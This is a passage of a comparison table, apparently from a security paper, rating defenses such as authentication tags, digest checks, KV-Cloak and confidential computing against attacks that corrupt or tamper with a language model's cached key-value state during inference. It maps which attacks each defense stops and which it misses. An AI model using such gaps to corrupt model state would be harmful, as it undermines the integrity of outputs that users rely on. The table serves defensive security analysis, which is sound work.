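| Selective recomputation | No effect | Reduces attack success (tested) | Repairs only recomputed entries | Repairs only recomputed entries |
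| Assignment validation | No effect | No effect | Detects changed block-table entries (tested) | No effect |
| Digest check by Yamamoto and Matsuura | No effect | No effect | Detects changed values at the next match (tested) | No effect outside the engine |
| Authentication tags, as in VeilKV | Stop them if the tag covers the tokens | Stop them only by refusing reuse after different text | Detect damage to stored copies, but not later damage in GPU memory | Detect changes (tested), unless the attacker has the key |
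| KV-Cloak | No effect | No effect | No effect | No check on contents |
| Confidential computing | No effect | No effect | Should detect faults in main memory; untested for GPU memory | Protects links inside the machine; other links and stores need their own protection |
| Recomputing the whole prompt | Avoids them | Avoids them | Removes old damage, but not new faults | Avoids it if the decode machine recomputes |
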